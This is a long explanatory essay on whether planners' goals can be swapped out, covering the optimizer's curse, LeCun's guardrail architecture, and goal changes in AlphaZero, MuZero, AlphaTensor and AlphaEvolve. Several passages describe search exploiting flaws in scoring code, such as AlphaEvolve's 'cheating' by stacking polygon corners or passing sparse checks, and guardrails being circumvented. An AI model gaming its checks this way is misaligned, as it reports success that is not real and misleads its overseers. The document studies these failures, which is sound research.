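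Suppose every plan is truly worth 0 and each score has a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With three plans, the best score averages 0.85, according to an example from the same paper, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*. For larger numbers of plans, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the average best score as about (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n plans. The table's last column shows a different kind of error, a flaw that gives one plan in 10,000 an enormous score.

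| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan | Chance that at least one plan exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | almost 100% |

The overrating from ordinary random error grows slowly, and search is still useful despite it. In a 2007 correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the overrating shrinks as the true values of the options lie further apart. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 and is really worth about 2.3. The best-looking of a million is really worth about 3.4, so the extra search still finds a better plan, but that plan is unlikely to be the best one available. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the chance that the top option on one measure is also the top option on a related measure falls as the number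 of options grows.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. A planner that compares ten plans will almost never find the flaw in the table's last column, but one that compares a million will almost certainly find and choose it. More search then makes the outcome worse. The heroin plan is an error of this kind because its score is completely wrong in a situation that no training example covered.

LeCun's planner also finds errors in the score more efficiently than random sampling does. Suppose a score's error is the sum of 100 parts, each either +0.1 or −0.1, and each depends on a different feature of the plan. The standard deviation is again 1, and the best of a million random plans has an error of a little under 5. A planner that can adjust each feature separately can make every part positive and reach an error of 10. Calculating how each action affects the cost makes these adjustments possible,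 but it doesn't show whether an adjustment improves the plan or exploits a mistake in the score.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which reduces unreliable scores more than reliable ones. Suppose plans are typically worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Plan A scores 3 with an error of 0.5, and plan B scores 5 with an error of 3. The correction multiplies each score by 1/(1 + error²), which leaves A with 2.4 and B with 0.5, so the planner should take A. But if every score is equally unreliable, the correction reduces them all by the same factor, so the planner's choice doesn't change.

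The correction therefore helps most when the planner can identify unreliable scores, which is difficult for plans unlike anything in its training data. A developer could penalise all unfamiliar plans, but Byrnes thinks the obvious ways of doing this would stop the machine from learning or inventing anything. Errors in the world model cause the same problem because search also favours plans whose consequences the model predicts too optimistically. In 2024, LeCun listed this among the unsolved problems, calling it "Preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space".

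### A fixed goal in a changing world model

Taylor's worry about translating a goal into new concepts applies to guardrails too. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the problem more exactly. In its example, a machine models the world using only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. When the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its objective no longer determines which states are good.

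De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. Let U be the utility function over the old model's states. The machine looks for a map φ that converts each state of the new model into probabilities over the old states, then scores the new state by averaging U over those probabilities. A good map lets either model reproduce the other's predictions about what each action does and what the machine will observe.

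He tested it on a corridor. The machine started with a model of the corridor that had four squares, and it could detect only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal was to stand at the right end. The corridor turned out to have five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program matched the ends correctly, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

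Other goals translate less clearly. In the same map, the new middle square corresponds to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. A guardrail that kept the machine off the old third square would apply to the new middle square at about half strength. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

LeCun's design makes this problem hard to avoid, because the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that the intrinsic cost probably reads the world model's internal variables instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that those variables change as the model learns, so a frozen cost may gradually stop measuring what its designers intended. The variables are also hard to label, since one may represent the machine's estimate of a person's physical comfort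 but leave out their distress. Another commenter proposed letting the world model learn very slowly, with major changes perhaps five years apart, so that people and their tools for reading the model could keep up. That would preserve the meaning of the guardrails, but it would lose much of the benefit of a machine that learns.

LeCun's recent experimental planners avoid part of the difficulty by taking the goal as a picture of the desired outcome. The same network encodes this picture and the robot's camera images, so developers can re-encode the picture after retraining the network. A guardrail such as "don't deceive anyone" is much harder to express as a picture.

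### How well learned objectives carry over

In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far a learned objective can be trusted outside its training domain. They collected 2,454 sequences of actions and observations from five text-based worlds and asked models to estimate, at each step, how close the agent was to a goal described in words. Their error measure is √(1 − ρ)/√2, where ρ is the correlation between estimated and true progress. Perfect estimates score 0, and estimates unrelated to the truth score 0.71.

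A separate reward model was trained on each of the five worlds and tested on all five. The table averages the models' results on the four worlds each hadn't seen, and compares them with the results of a simple rule that assumes steady progress at every step.

| Trained on | Error in that world | Average error in the other four | Steady-progress rule in the same four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
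| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Shen and colleagues calculate that the models' error rose by an average of 138 per cent in new domains. No model did better than the steady-progress rule outside its own world. The shopping model's estimates had essentially no correlation with true progress in three of the other four worlds. A planner that used one of these models as its objective in a new domain would be optimising a score almost unrelated to true progress.

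StateFactory reduced the problem by describing the state differently. It uses a language model to break each observation into objects and their attributes, such as a mug, its colour and its location. It describes the goal in the same form and scores the similarity between the two descriptions. Its error was 0.30 without any training on the five worlds, close to the 0.28 of a reward model trained on all of them. Most of the gain came from the structure. Comparing raw observations with the goal gave an error of 0.57, and comparing whole objects gave 0.35. In a whole-object description such as "blue mug on the table", the colour can obscure a change of location.

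Using the scores to rank candidate actions also raised an agent's success rate from 34 to 56 per cent on household tasks and from 23 to 35 per cent on science tasks. This is good evidence that a goal slot can accept new goals in words, but weaker evidence about safety. The recorded sequences came from experts, human shoppers or random actions, and none came from a search for situations that the scorer overrates. Ranking a few candidate actions is also a much easier test than letting a planner optimise against the score.

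### LeCun's reply and the state of the programme

LeCun would address the alignment problem through trial and error, testing systems in isolated environments before release. He argues that law-making has already given people experience in designing objectives for powerful entities. He also thinks fears of a takeover wrongly project human nature onto machines, since intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People will design the machines' goals and need not include such a desire.

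The comparison with law supports the use of guardrails but also exposes a weakness in them. Laws constrain companies reasonably well without being perfect, but companies find loopholes, and legislatures close them by changing the law. An immutable guardrail can't change during use, so developers would have to correct it between versions. Testing can find a guardrail's mistakes if the test uses as much search as the finished machine. If testers examine only 1,000 plans, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw that affects one plan in 10,000, and a planner that considers a million will almost certainly find it later. The tests must also resemble the real world closely enough for the same flaws to appear. Byrnes's argument about batteries and solar cells doesn't require the machine to have a desire to dominate.

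A more modest defence is that the alternatives are no better. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, concedes that nobody can prove a version of LeCun's design safe, but says the same of fine-tuning on human feedback and other practical methods. That comparison is fair. Developers can also inspect, test and correct an explicit guardrail more easily than a disposition spread through a network's weights. But this defence is much weaker than LeCun's claim in 2024 that guardrails can make machines "safe by construction".

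AMI Labs, which is pursuing this programme, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would begin with fundamental research instead of a quick product (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). Its chief research and innovation officer, Pascale Fung, co-wrote the StateFactory study. The company aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe", but LeCun gave no definite date for its first world model (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In June, Tech Times reported that new papers from his circle showed current models were still brittle (*Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026).

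In his April 2026 lecture, LeCun still describes the complete architecture as a long-term vision. The planning results he presents come from systems that try to reach a target state, and the guardrails appear only in diagrams.

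## One search method trained for many different goals

LeCun's full design exists only in outline, but researchers have been giving other planners new goals for years, usually by retraining them from scratch. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about design-time separation.

### Three board games

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. AlphaGo Zero assumed that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value, which is true in Go but not in chess. It also estimated the probability of winning, which doesn't account for draws. Silver and colleagues dropped the symmetries and had the network predict the expected result rather than the probability of winning. They then used the same search, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration during training according to the usual number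 of legal moves in each game. They also had to supply each game's rules and a way to encode its board and moves as numbers.

A separate network had to learn everything else for each game, starting from random weights and training for 700,000 steps. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games.

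| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

This is weaker evidence about goals than it seems, because the objective in all three games is to win. The games differ mainly in the board, the pieces and the legal moves. A better test would keep those fixed and change what counts as success.

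### Chess with different rules

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess, with the same settings each time. Eight of them change which moves are legal, for example by banning castling or letting pawns move sideways. The ninth changes only the score for stalemate, which occurs when the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. Stalemate is a draw in ordinary chess, but in this version the player who forces it wins.

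AlphaZero learned the variant without difficulty. When it played itself at a minute per move, White scored 51.1 per cent, against 50.8 per cent in ordinary chess. The researchers couldn't measure its strength because there was no other strong player of the variant to test it against. They relied on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and assumed that such small rule changes would leave the programs about equally strong. The new goal is also very close to the old one, since checkmate still wins, so this was an easier test than training a program to lose as fast as possible.

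### 57 video games

The Atari games MuZero plays have more varied goals than the board games, because each awards points for different things. The objective is the discounted total of those points. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the search method from the board games but cut the number of simulations per move and changed how the network learns rewards and values. MuZero had to learn a new world model, value function and policy prior for each game.

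The differing scales of the scores caused a problem. An exploration bonus of about 1 makes no difference to the search if an action's average result Q is in the thousands. The researchers could have adjusted the bonus by hand for each game. Instead, they rescaled Q using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far:

Q̄ = (Q − min) / (max − min)

If the values in a tree run from 2,000 to 6,000, an action worth 5,000 counts as 0.75. An action worth 5 counts the same in a tree whose values run from 2 to 6. The search therefore doesn't have to be adjusted for the units the goal uses.

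MuZero's median score across the 57 Atari games was 2,041 per cent, on a scale where a human tester gets 100 per cent. It beat R2D2, the best earlier system, in 42 of them. Without being given the rules, it also matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches far longer than those it had trained with, while in Atari the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

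### Faster matrix multiplication

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applying it recursively to 4×4 matrices takes 49 multiplications instead of 64.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a one-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the matrix product. Each move subtracts a simpler table, built from three lists of numbers, and corresponds to one multiplication in the finished method. The player aims to reach a table of zeros. The player loses 1 point per move, so a solution with 47 multiplications scores −47, and running out of moves brings a further penalty.

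Their program, AlphaTensor, kept AlphaZero's combination of tree search and a network trained on its own games. But the game usually has more than a trillion possible moves, so the search could consider only a sample proposed by the network. The researchers also designed a new type of network and trained it on five million practice problems with known solutions, which they made by choosing the moves first and adding up their tables. With these additions, the program did substantially better than plain AlphaZero. The method therefore needed much more adaptation for this game than it did between chess and shogi.

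After about a week of training, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. This method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1.

Fawzi and colleagues then changed the goal. The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to how fast a method runs on a real chip, so they added a second reward at the end of each game:

r′ = r + λ·b

Here r is the original reward, b is the negative of the running time, and λ sets how much speed matters. The rest of the game stayed the same, and the program was trained for the new objective. The resulting methods used as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but ran faster because the chip's software could combine the additions efficiently. Methods tuned for an Nvidia chip did less well on a Google chip, and vice versa. This is clearer evidence than the board games, because only the objective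 changed and it led to a different kind of solution.

### Video compression

A video encoder must choose how coarsely to compress each frame. If it uses too much data on a quiet opening, a busy scene later will look bad. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make these choices for VP9, a common video format. Its objective was the best picture quality within a target data rate.

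This objective was hard to turn into a reward. The researchers got poor results from subtracting a penalty for exceeding the target, and the right size of penalty differs from video to video. Instead, they made the agent compete against its own past average on the same video and target. If neither the new attempt nor the average exceeds the target, the agent gets +1 for better quality and −1 for worse. Otherwise, the reward depends on which exceeds the target by less.

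For example, suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and the past average is 500. A new attempt at 510 with better quality gets +1, but one at 530 gets −1 regardless of quality.

The agent also had to learn to predict measurements of the encoding. Mandhane and colleagues found these predictions crucial for learning how the encoder behaves, so MuZero's usual training on rewards, values and policies wasn't enough.

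The best version reduced the data needed for a given quality by 6.28 per cent on average, across 3,062 test clips. It exceeded the target in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for the standard encoder. However, the reward measured quality by the size of the errors in individual pixels. When quality was measured by VMAF, which is meant to reflect how good a video looks to people, the reduction was only 1.88 per cent.

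Mandhane and colleagues suggest putting VMAF into the reward, but that would mean training a new agent. Because encoding has to be fast, the finished agent doesn't search and instead takes the choice the network ranks highest for each frame. Users can still change one part of its goal, the target data rate, which is an input they can set anywhere between 256 and 768 kilobits per second.

### Goals that arrive in writing

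In general game playing, a research field that has held competitions since 2005, programs must play games they have never seen. Each program receives a formal description of the game shortly before play starts. Some lines of the description define the legal moves and their effects, and others define how many points each player gets for each final position. An organiser could turn noughts and crosses into a game of avoiding three in a row by editing the lines about points, and the same program would play it.

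Several successful programs in these competitions used tree search, but evaluated positions by playing random games to the end instead of using a trained value network. Like the planner HSP, they separate the objective from the search at run time, but they have little time to learn what good play looks like. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to be both general and strong, but much of that strength came from training on one game at a time.

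### AlphaEvolve: a scoring function as the goal

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, can also take a new goal without training. The user writes a program that scores candidate solutions and supplies a simple first attempt. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) says that a person defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?"

AlphaEvolve searches over computer programs instead of game moves. It gives a language model some of the better programs found so far, along with their scores. The model proposes edits, the scoring function grades the result, and the new program goes into a database that later rounds draw from. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

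In one run, Novikov and colleagues worked on AlphaTensor's problem of multiplying matrices. The first program was a standard numerical method that starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them towards a valid solution. The scoring function ran each new program from several random starts and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number. A program could therefore improve its score by becoming more reliable before it broke any record.

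The language model then rewrote much of the method over 15 rounds of edits. It changed the numbers' starting values and how the program adjusts them, added random noise, and introduced a penalty that pushes the numbers towards integers or half-integers. The evolved method found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Unlike AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method, this isn't limited to arithmetic modulo 2.

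The same system has worked with very different scoring functions:

| What the score measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiplications for 4×4 complex matrices | 48, down from 49 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions | 593, up from 592 |
| How well jobs fit onto machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of total computing resources recovered |
| Running time of a program used to train Google's Gemini models | 23% faster on average |

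*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one of the simpler problems, beating the best published result cost a few dollars in language model use.

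*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that this kind of search needs no training on the specific problem. The language model acts as a policy prior, and because it has learned from so much code, it can suggest sensible programs for many different goals. This fits Millidge's claim that a replaceable goal takes a lot of computation, because the flexibility comes from the computation Google used to train the model, and AlphaEvolve still has to run a new search for each goal.

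Several successors use the same arrangement. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Others give up some flexibility. *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs* (2026) describes ThetaEvolve, which adds reinforcement learning during the search. TTT-Discover adapts the language model's weights to a single problem. A model adapted this way retains some information about its goal, much as AlphaZero's network does.

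### A score also has to guide the search

A scoring function can describe a goal perfectly and still be of little use in a search. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The natural score is the number of cylinders that touch, but it doesn't improve when two cylinders move closer together without touching. AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

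*On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) likewise found AlphaEvolve sensitive to the choice of score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Mandhane and colleagues had the same difficulty with video. In each case, people could state what they wanted long before they had a score that would produce it.

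Advice also affects how well the search works. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property, in a space of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q·log q points. When they told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, it soon found sets that left out nearly that many, and later found sets that matched. At q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 11 times q·log q, ignoring constant factors. The goal was the same, but the system needed information about it that the score didn't provide.

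### When the search exploits the score

A scoring function can also reward the wrong thing, and search is good at finding such flaws. The mathematician Terence Tao, who took part in the study of 67 problems, writes in a 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the scoring code. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The code accepted distances equal to within a tiny margin, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place.

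Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". It also arose when code checked a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the code tests it only at multiples of 1/1000. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Some experiments used a cheap language model to help with scoring, and AlphaEvolve exploited that model's mistakes too.

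Mathematicians can often repair such flaws because they know exactly what counts as a valid answer. In the matrix problem, Novikov and colleagues rounded every number to the nearest whole or half value before checking the solution, so an approximate answer couldn't pass as an exact one.

### What the successful goals have in common

These results are good evidence that the method is largely neutral between goals that a computer can score. Nothing in tree search favors winning over forcing stalemate, or an algorithm with few multiplications over one with a short running time. But researchers chose goals they had reason to think would work, so we can't infer from these results how often the method would succeed with goals in general.

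The goals' most important shared feature is that a computer can score them quickly. AlphaZero's training in each game used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, almost 2.9 billion in all, each labelled with the result of its game. A computer can supply those labels because it can play out a game quickly and determine the result from the rules. Nobody could get results that quickly for a goal such as reducing poverty over ten years. Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that needs manual experiments. Developers could replace the slow measurement with a simulator or a learned score, but the search may then exploit errors in that substitute.

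Most of the tasks were also closed, meaning that the program could affect nothing outside them. A chess program can change only the board, so an objective that ignores everything else does no damage. These successes are therefore weak evidence of how a planner with a narrow goal would behave when its actions could affect other things that matter. The data centre scheduler is a partial exception, since it affects real machines. But AlphaEvolve's formula only ranks machines that Google's existing software has already identified as able to run the job, so even a bad formula couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine.

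The trained planners also had their goals before training began. Fawzi and colleagues trained a version of AlphaTensor for running time, rather than just changing the reward of the version trained to minimise multiplications. AlphaEvolve and the general game players can accept a goal later, but someone has to write it as code or formal rules.

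## Giving a new goal to a model trained on reward

Changing a planner's goal after training is a harder test than choosing the goal before training. The test is especially hard for MuZero, because the old reward shapes its world model as well as its value function and policy prior.

### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero learns from recorded play. An encoder turns the observation at one moment into an internal state, and the model steps that state forward through the next five recorded actions. At each step the network predicts a reward, a value and a policy, and training reduces the sum of three errors:

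loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The target for the reward is the one that the program really received. In board games, the target for the value is the final result. In Atari games, it is the discounted sum of the next few rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows. The target for the policy is the share of visits that each action received in the tree search. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.)

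Schrittwieser and colleagues let the internal state contain anything that makes the three predictions accurate, even if it doesn't match the observations or the true state of the game. All three predictions depend on the old goal.

### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which differences between models matter to a planner. Planners often compute values by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number, the update is

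T_π v(s) = average of [r + γ·v(s′)]

The average is over the actions π might take in state s and the next states s′ that might follow. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

Suppose a block is red or blue and lies on a table or in a tray. A robot can push the block into the tray or paint it red. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the block in the tray. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a block that stays in the tray forever has a value of 10. One model represents the block's position and colour, and another represents only its position. The two models are value-equivalent for all policies and functions that ignore colour.

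Under a new goal, the robot receives 1 for each step that begins with a red block. In the smaller model, a red block on the table and a blue block on the table are the same state, so any reward computed from it must be the same for both. If half the blocks in the training data were red, the best guess for the reward is 0.5 in every state, and every plan scores 5. The table gives the value of each first move when the robot starts with a blue block on the table, assuming the best moves afterwards.

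| First move | Old goal, full model | Old goal, model without colour | New goal, full model | New goal, model without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 5 |
| Paint | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |

The smaller model works just as well for the old goal and is easier to learn, but running more simulations in the search cannot make it useful for the new goal.

Grimm and colleagues proved that fewer models remain equivalent as the sets of policies and functions grow. When the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model is left. In a world with finitely many states, smaller sets are enough if their members can be combined to produce all the others, but they still have to be large. With 100 states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities has 40,000 entries. If the policies cover all four actions and there are ten independent functions, up to 36,000 entries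 may remain undetermined. Determining all of them takes 100 independent functions, a requirement much like that of reward-free exploration.

MuZero's training covers far fewer functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) defined a looser standard, which requires a model to give only the correct value function for each policy in a set. In that paper, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper limit on the model's error by this standard. If colour doesn't affect the value of any policy in the set, a model can predict every colour change wrongly and still meet the standard. A policy of pushing only red blocks would expose the mistake, but an agent rewarded for position has no reason to act that way.

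Several models generally meet the looser standard, even when the set contains every policy, and all of them lead to an optimal policy for the original reward. A model that allows perfect planning for one goal therefore may not support planning for another.

An agent with limited memory in a complicated world may have to leave things out of its model. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, imagine many small worlds that run side by side. The reward per step is at most 1 in the first world, 1/2 in the second, and 1/100 in the hundredth. A limited agent does best to learn the first few worlds and ignore the others. If someone later gives it a goal in the hundredth world, its model will be of little help.

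### What MuZero's model keeps in practice

Real networks don't discard information as neatly as the model of the block does. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a separate decoder to redraw the screen from MuZero's internal states, without letting this training change those states. In the game Chaser, the internal state for the current moment contained the precise position of the player's character, but the model's predictions of later states did not. When the researchers also trained MuZero to reconstruct images, it could predict the position several steps ahead. The character's position affects the score, so training on reward doesn't guarantee that the model will keep all the information that even the old goal needs.

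Random events cause a different problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a model makes random predictions, losses like MuZero's favour predictions that vary too little.

Suppose a door opens half the time, and an open door is worth 1 and a closed one 0. A model that samples the two outcomes with the right probabilities will pick the wrong one half the time, so its average squared error in value is 0.5. A model that always predicts an imaginary state worth 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. Both models give the right average value. But if a later goal requires the agent to walk through an open door and knock on a closed one, the second model can't be used to plan for it, because it never predicts either an open door or a closed one.

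The original MuZero makes no random predictions, so this flaw in the loss doesn't affect it. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that such a model can be good enough for one-step decisions in a random world. However, their proof is about predicting values correctly for the original goal, and a new goal has different values.

### Search outside familiar behaviour

A model that keeps the right information can still make poor predictions about actions the agent rarely takes. He and colleagues measured this in 80 MuZero agents, of which 30 were trained to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout. Starting from states that the agents reached in normal play, they listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and compared the model's predicted rewards for each sequence with the real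 ones. The error grew as the sequences became less likely under the agent's own policy.

They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a better policy doesn't score higher under the model, searching more deeply in the model won't find that policy. Changing the goal could make this worse, since the best behaviour for the new goal may be even less like anything the agent has done.

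In another experiment, He and colleagues did something like what an engineer might do after replacing the reward. They removed the two parts of the search that store the results of earlier training, giving all actions equal prior probabilities and replacing the value network with random play inside the learned model. This search had some success in Cart Pole, though much less than the same search with the true dynamics. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

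The agents failed at the goal they had trained for, which is strong evidence that MuZero's model can't easily support search by itself. But the model may not be the only cause. Random play is a crude way to estimate values, and in Breakout, removing the prior hurt performance no more with the learned model than with the true dynamics.

The policy prior normally keeps the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, the simulated paths had smaller errors with the prior than without it.

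### How much search adds after training

Search is the part of a planner that could act on a new reward immediately. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much search contributes to MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, small-board Go and simulated robots. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100 per cent, agents that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7 per cent, and agents that searched during training but not afterwards reached 90.3 per cent. Searching at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself upright.

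Extra search didn't help much either. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn instead of following the prior. Performance collapsed, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. The value function was the only learned component left in that test, and it seems to have been badly wrong about actions that the policy rarely chose.

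Some of these weaknesses have little to do with value equivalence. Hamrick and colleagues repeated several experiments with a version of MuZero that also learned to reconstruct its observations, and the overall pattern didn't change. They concluded that in difficult environments, search needs a good policy or value function to guide it. If the policy and value function already work in a new situation, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model. But neither can be expected to work when the goal is new.

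But these figures probably understate how useful search would be after a change of goal, because MuZero's network had already learned most of what search could add for the old goal and would have learned none of this for a new one. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) provides some evidence for this with MPAIL2, a robot planner that learns its reward from demonstrations, so the reward changes during training. Early on, when the reward was changing fast, acting on the planner's choices succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than acting on the policy alone. Once the reward had settled, the policy did better than the planner.

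### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up an object or pushing it. The agents took camera images as input and trained on 10 or 45 tasks for 50 million frames before attempting new ones. The researchers also fine-tuned them on the new tasks for 10 million frames. For comparison, they built a Q-learning agent that was as similar to MuZero as possible but had no world model or search.

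| Success rate | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 97.6% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| Unseen tasks | 26.5% | 25.0% | 6.8% |
| Unseen tasks after fine-tuning | 94.1% | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| 45 training tasks | 77.2% | 74.9% | 55.9% |
| Unseen tasks | 17.7% | 18.5% | 10.8% |
| Unseen tasks after fine-tuning | 76.7% | 81.7% | 78.1% |

MuZero lost most of its success on unseen tasks, though it still did better than Q-learning. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost success. With 45 training tasks, however, Q-learning did slightly better than plain MuZero after fine-tuning.

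The agent wasn't given the new reward function, so this was not a clean swap of the objective. It had to work out the task from what it saw, with a reward predictor learned from the old tasks. A person placed in front of a drawer and a block without instructions might also do the wrong thing. The low scores therefore don't show how well MuZero could plan with its model if it were given the reward function for a new goal.

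Anand and colleagues suggest several explanations. The training data came mostly from behaviour that suited the old tasks, so the model may have been inaccurate for other behaviour. Training on reward may also have biased the model towards features that mattered for the old tasks. During fine-tuning, the agent still had to discover what earned a reward, which they think could be the main obstacle. The agent also had a memory of only 15 frames, which may have been too few to infer the task.

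The results are some evidence that missing visual detail isn't the main cause. In Procgen, a set of games where the levels change but the kind of reward stays the same, learning to reconstruct images raised MuZero's score from 0.50 to 0.57. It made almost no difference on the unseen Meta-World tasks, probably because a better model of the world is of limited use to an agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to do.

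### Agents with other training signals

He and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to agents that learn from more than rewards, values and policies. TD-MPC2 is one such agent. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for research on world models, describes TD-MPC2's training losses. Besides predicting rewards and values, TD-MPC2 learns to predict its own next internal state, and a loss compares this prediction with the encoder's output for the next real observation.

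This extra loss doesn't force the model to keep information that other goals need, because it only compares one internal state with another. An encoder that ignored colour could satisfy it perfectly, and so could one that gave every observation the same internal state. The reward and value losses discourage the second case, so the old goal still strongly influences what the model represents.

Letting the reward shape the encoder can also cause problems when the reward changes. In one test of MPAIL2, the reward and value losses trained the encoder, as they do in TD-MPC2. The internal states collapsed in four of five runs, so the reward could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's attempts. The robot's total successes fell by more than half.

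TD-MPC2's value function can be inaccurate even when the goal stays the same. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested it on a simulated running dog, using actions from a much stronger policy. A version trained without the planner gave nearly the same estimate for every episode, and the estimates were far too low. Training with the planner partly corrected this, because the planner also tries many random actions. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that the standard training method instead leads to persistent overestimation. It attributes this to a mismatch between the planner, whose behaviour supplies the data, and the learned policy. A new goal would probably widen that mismatch.

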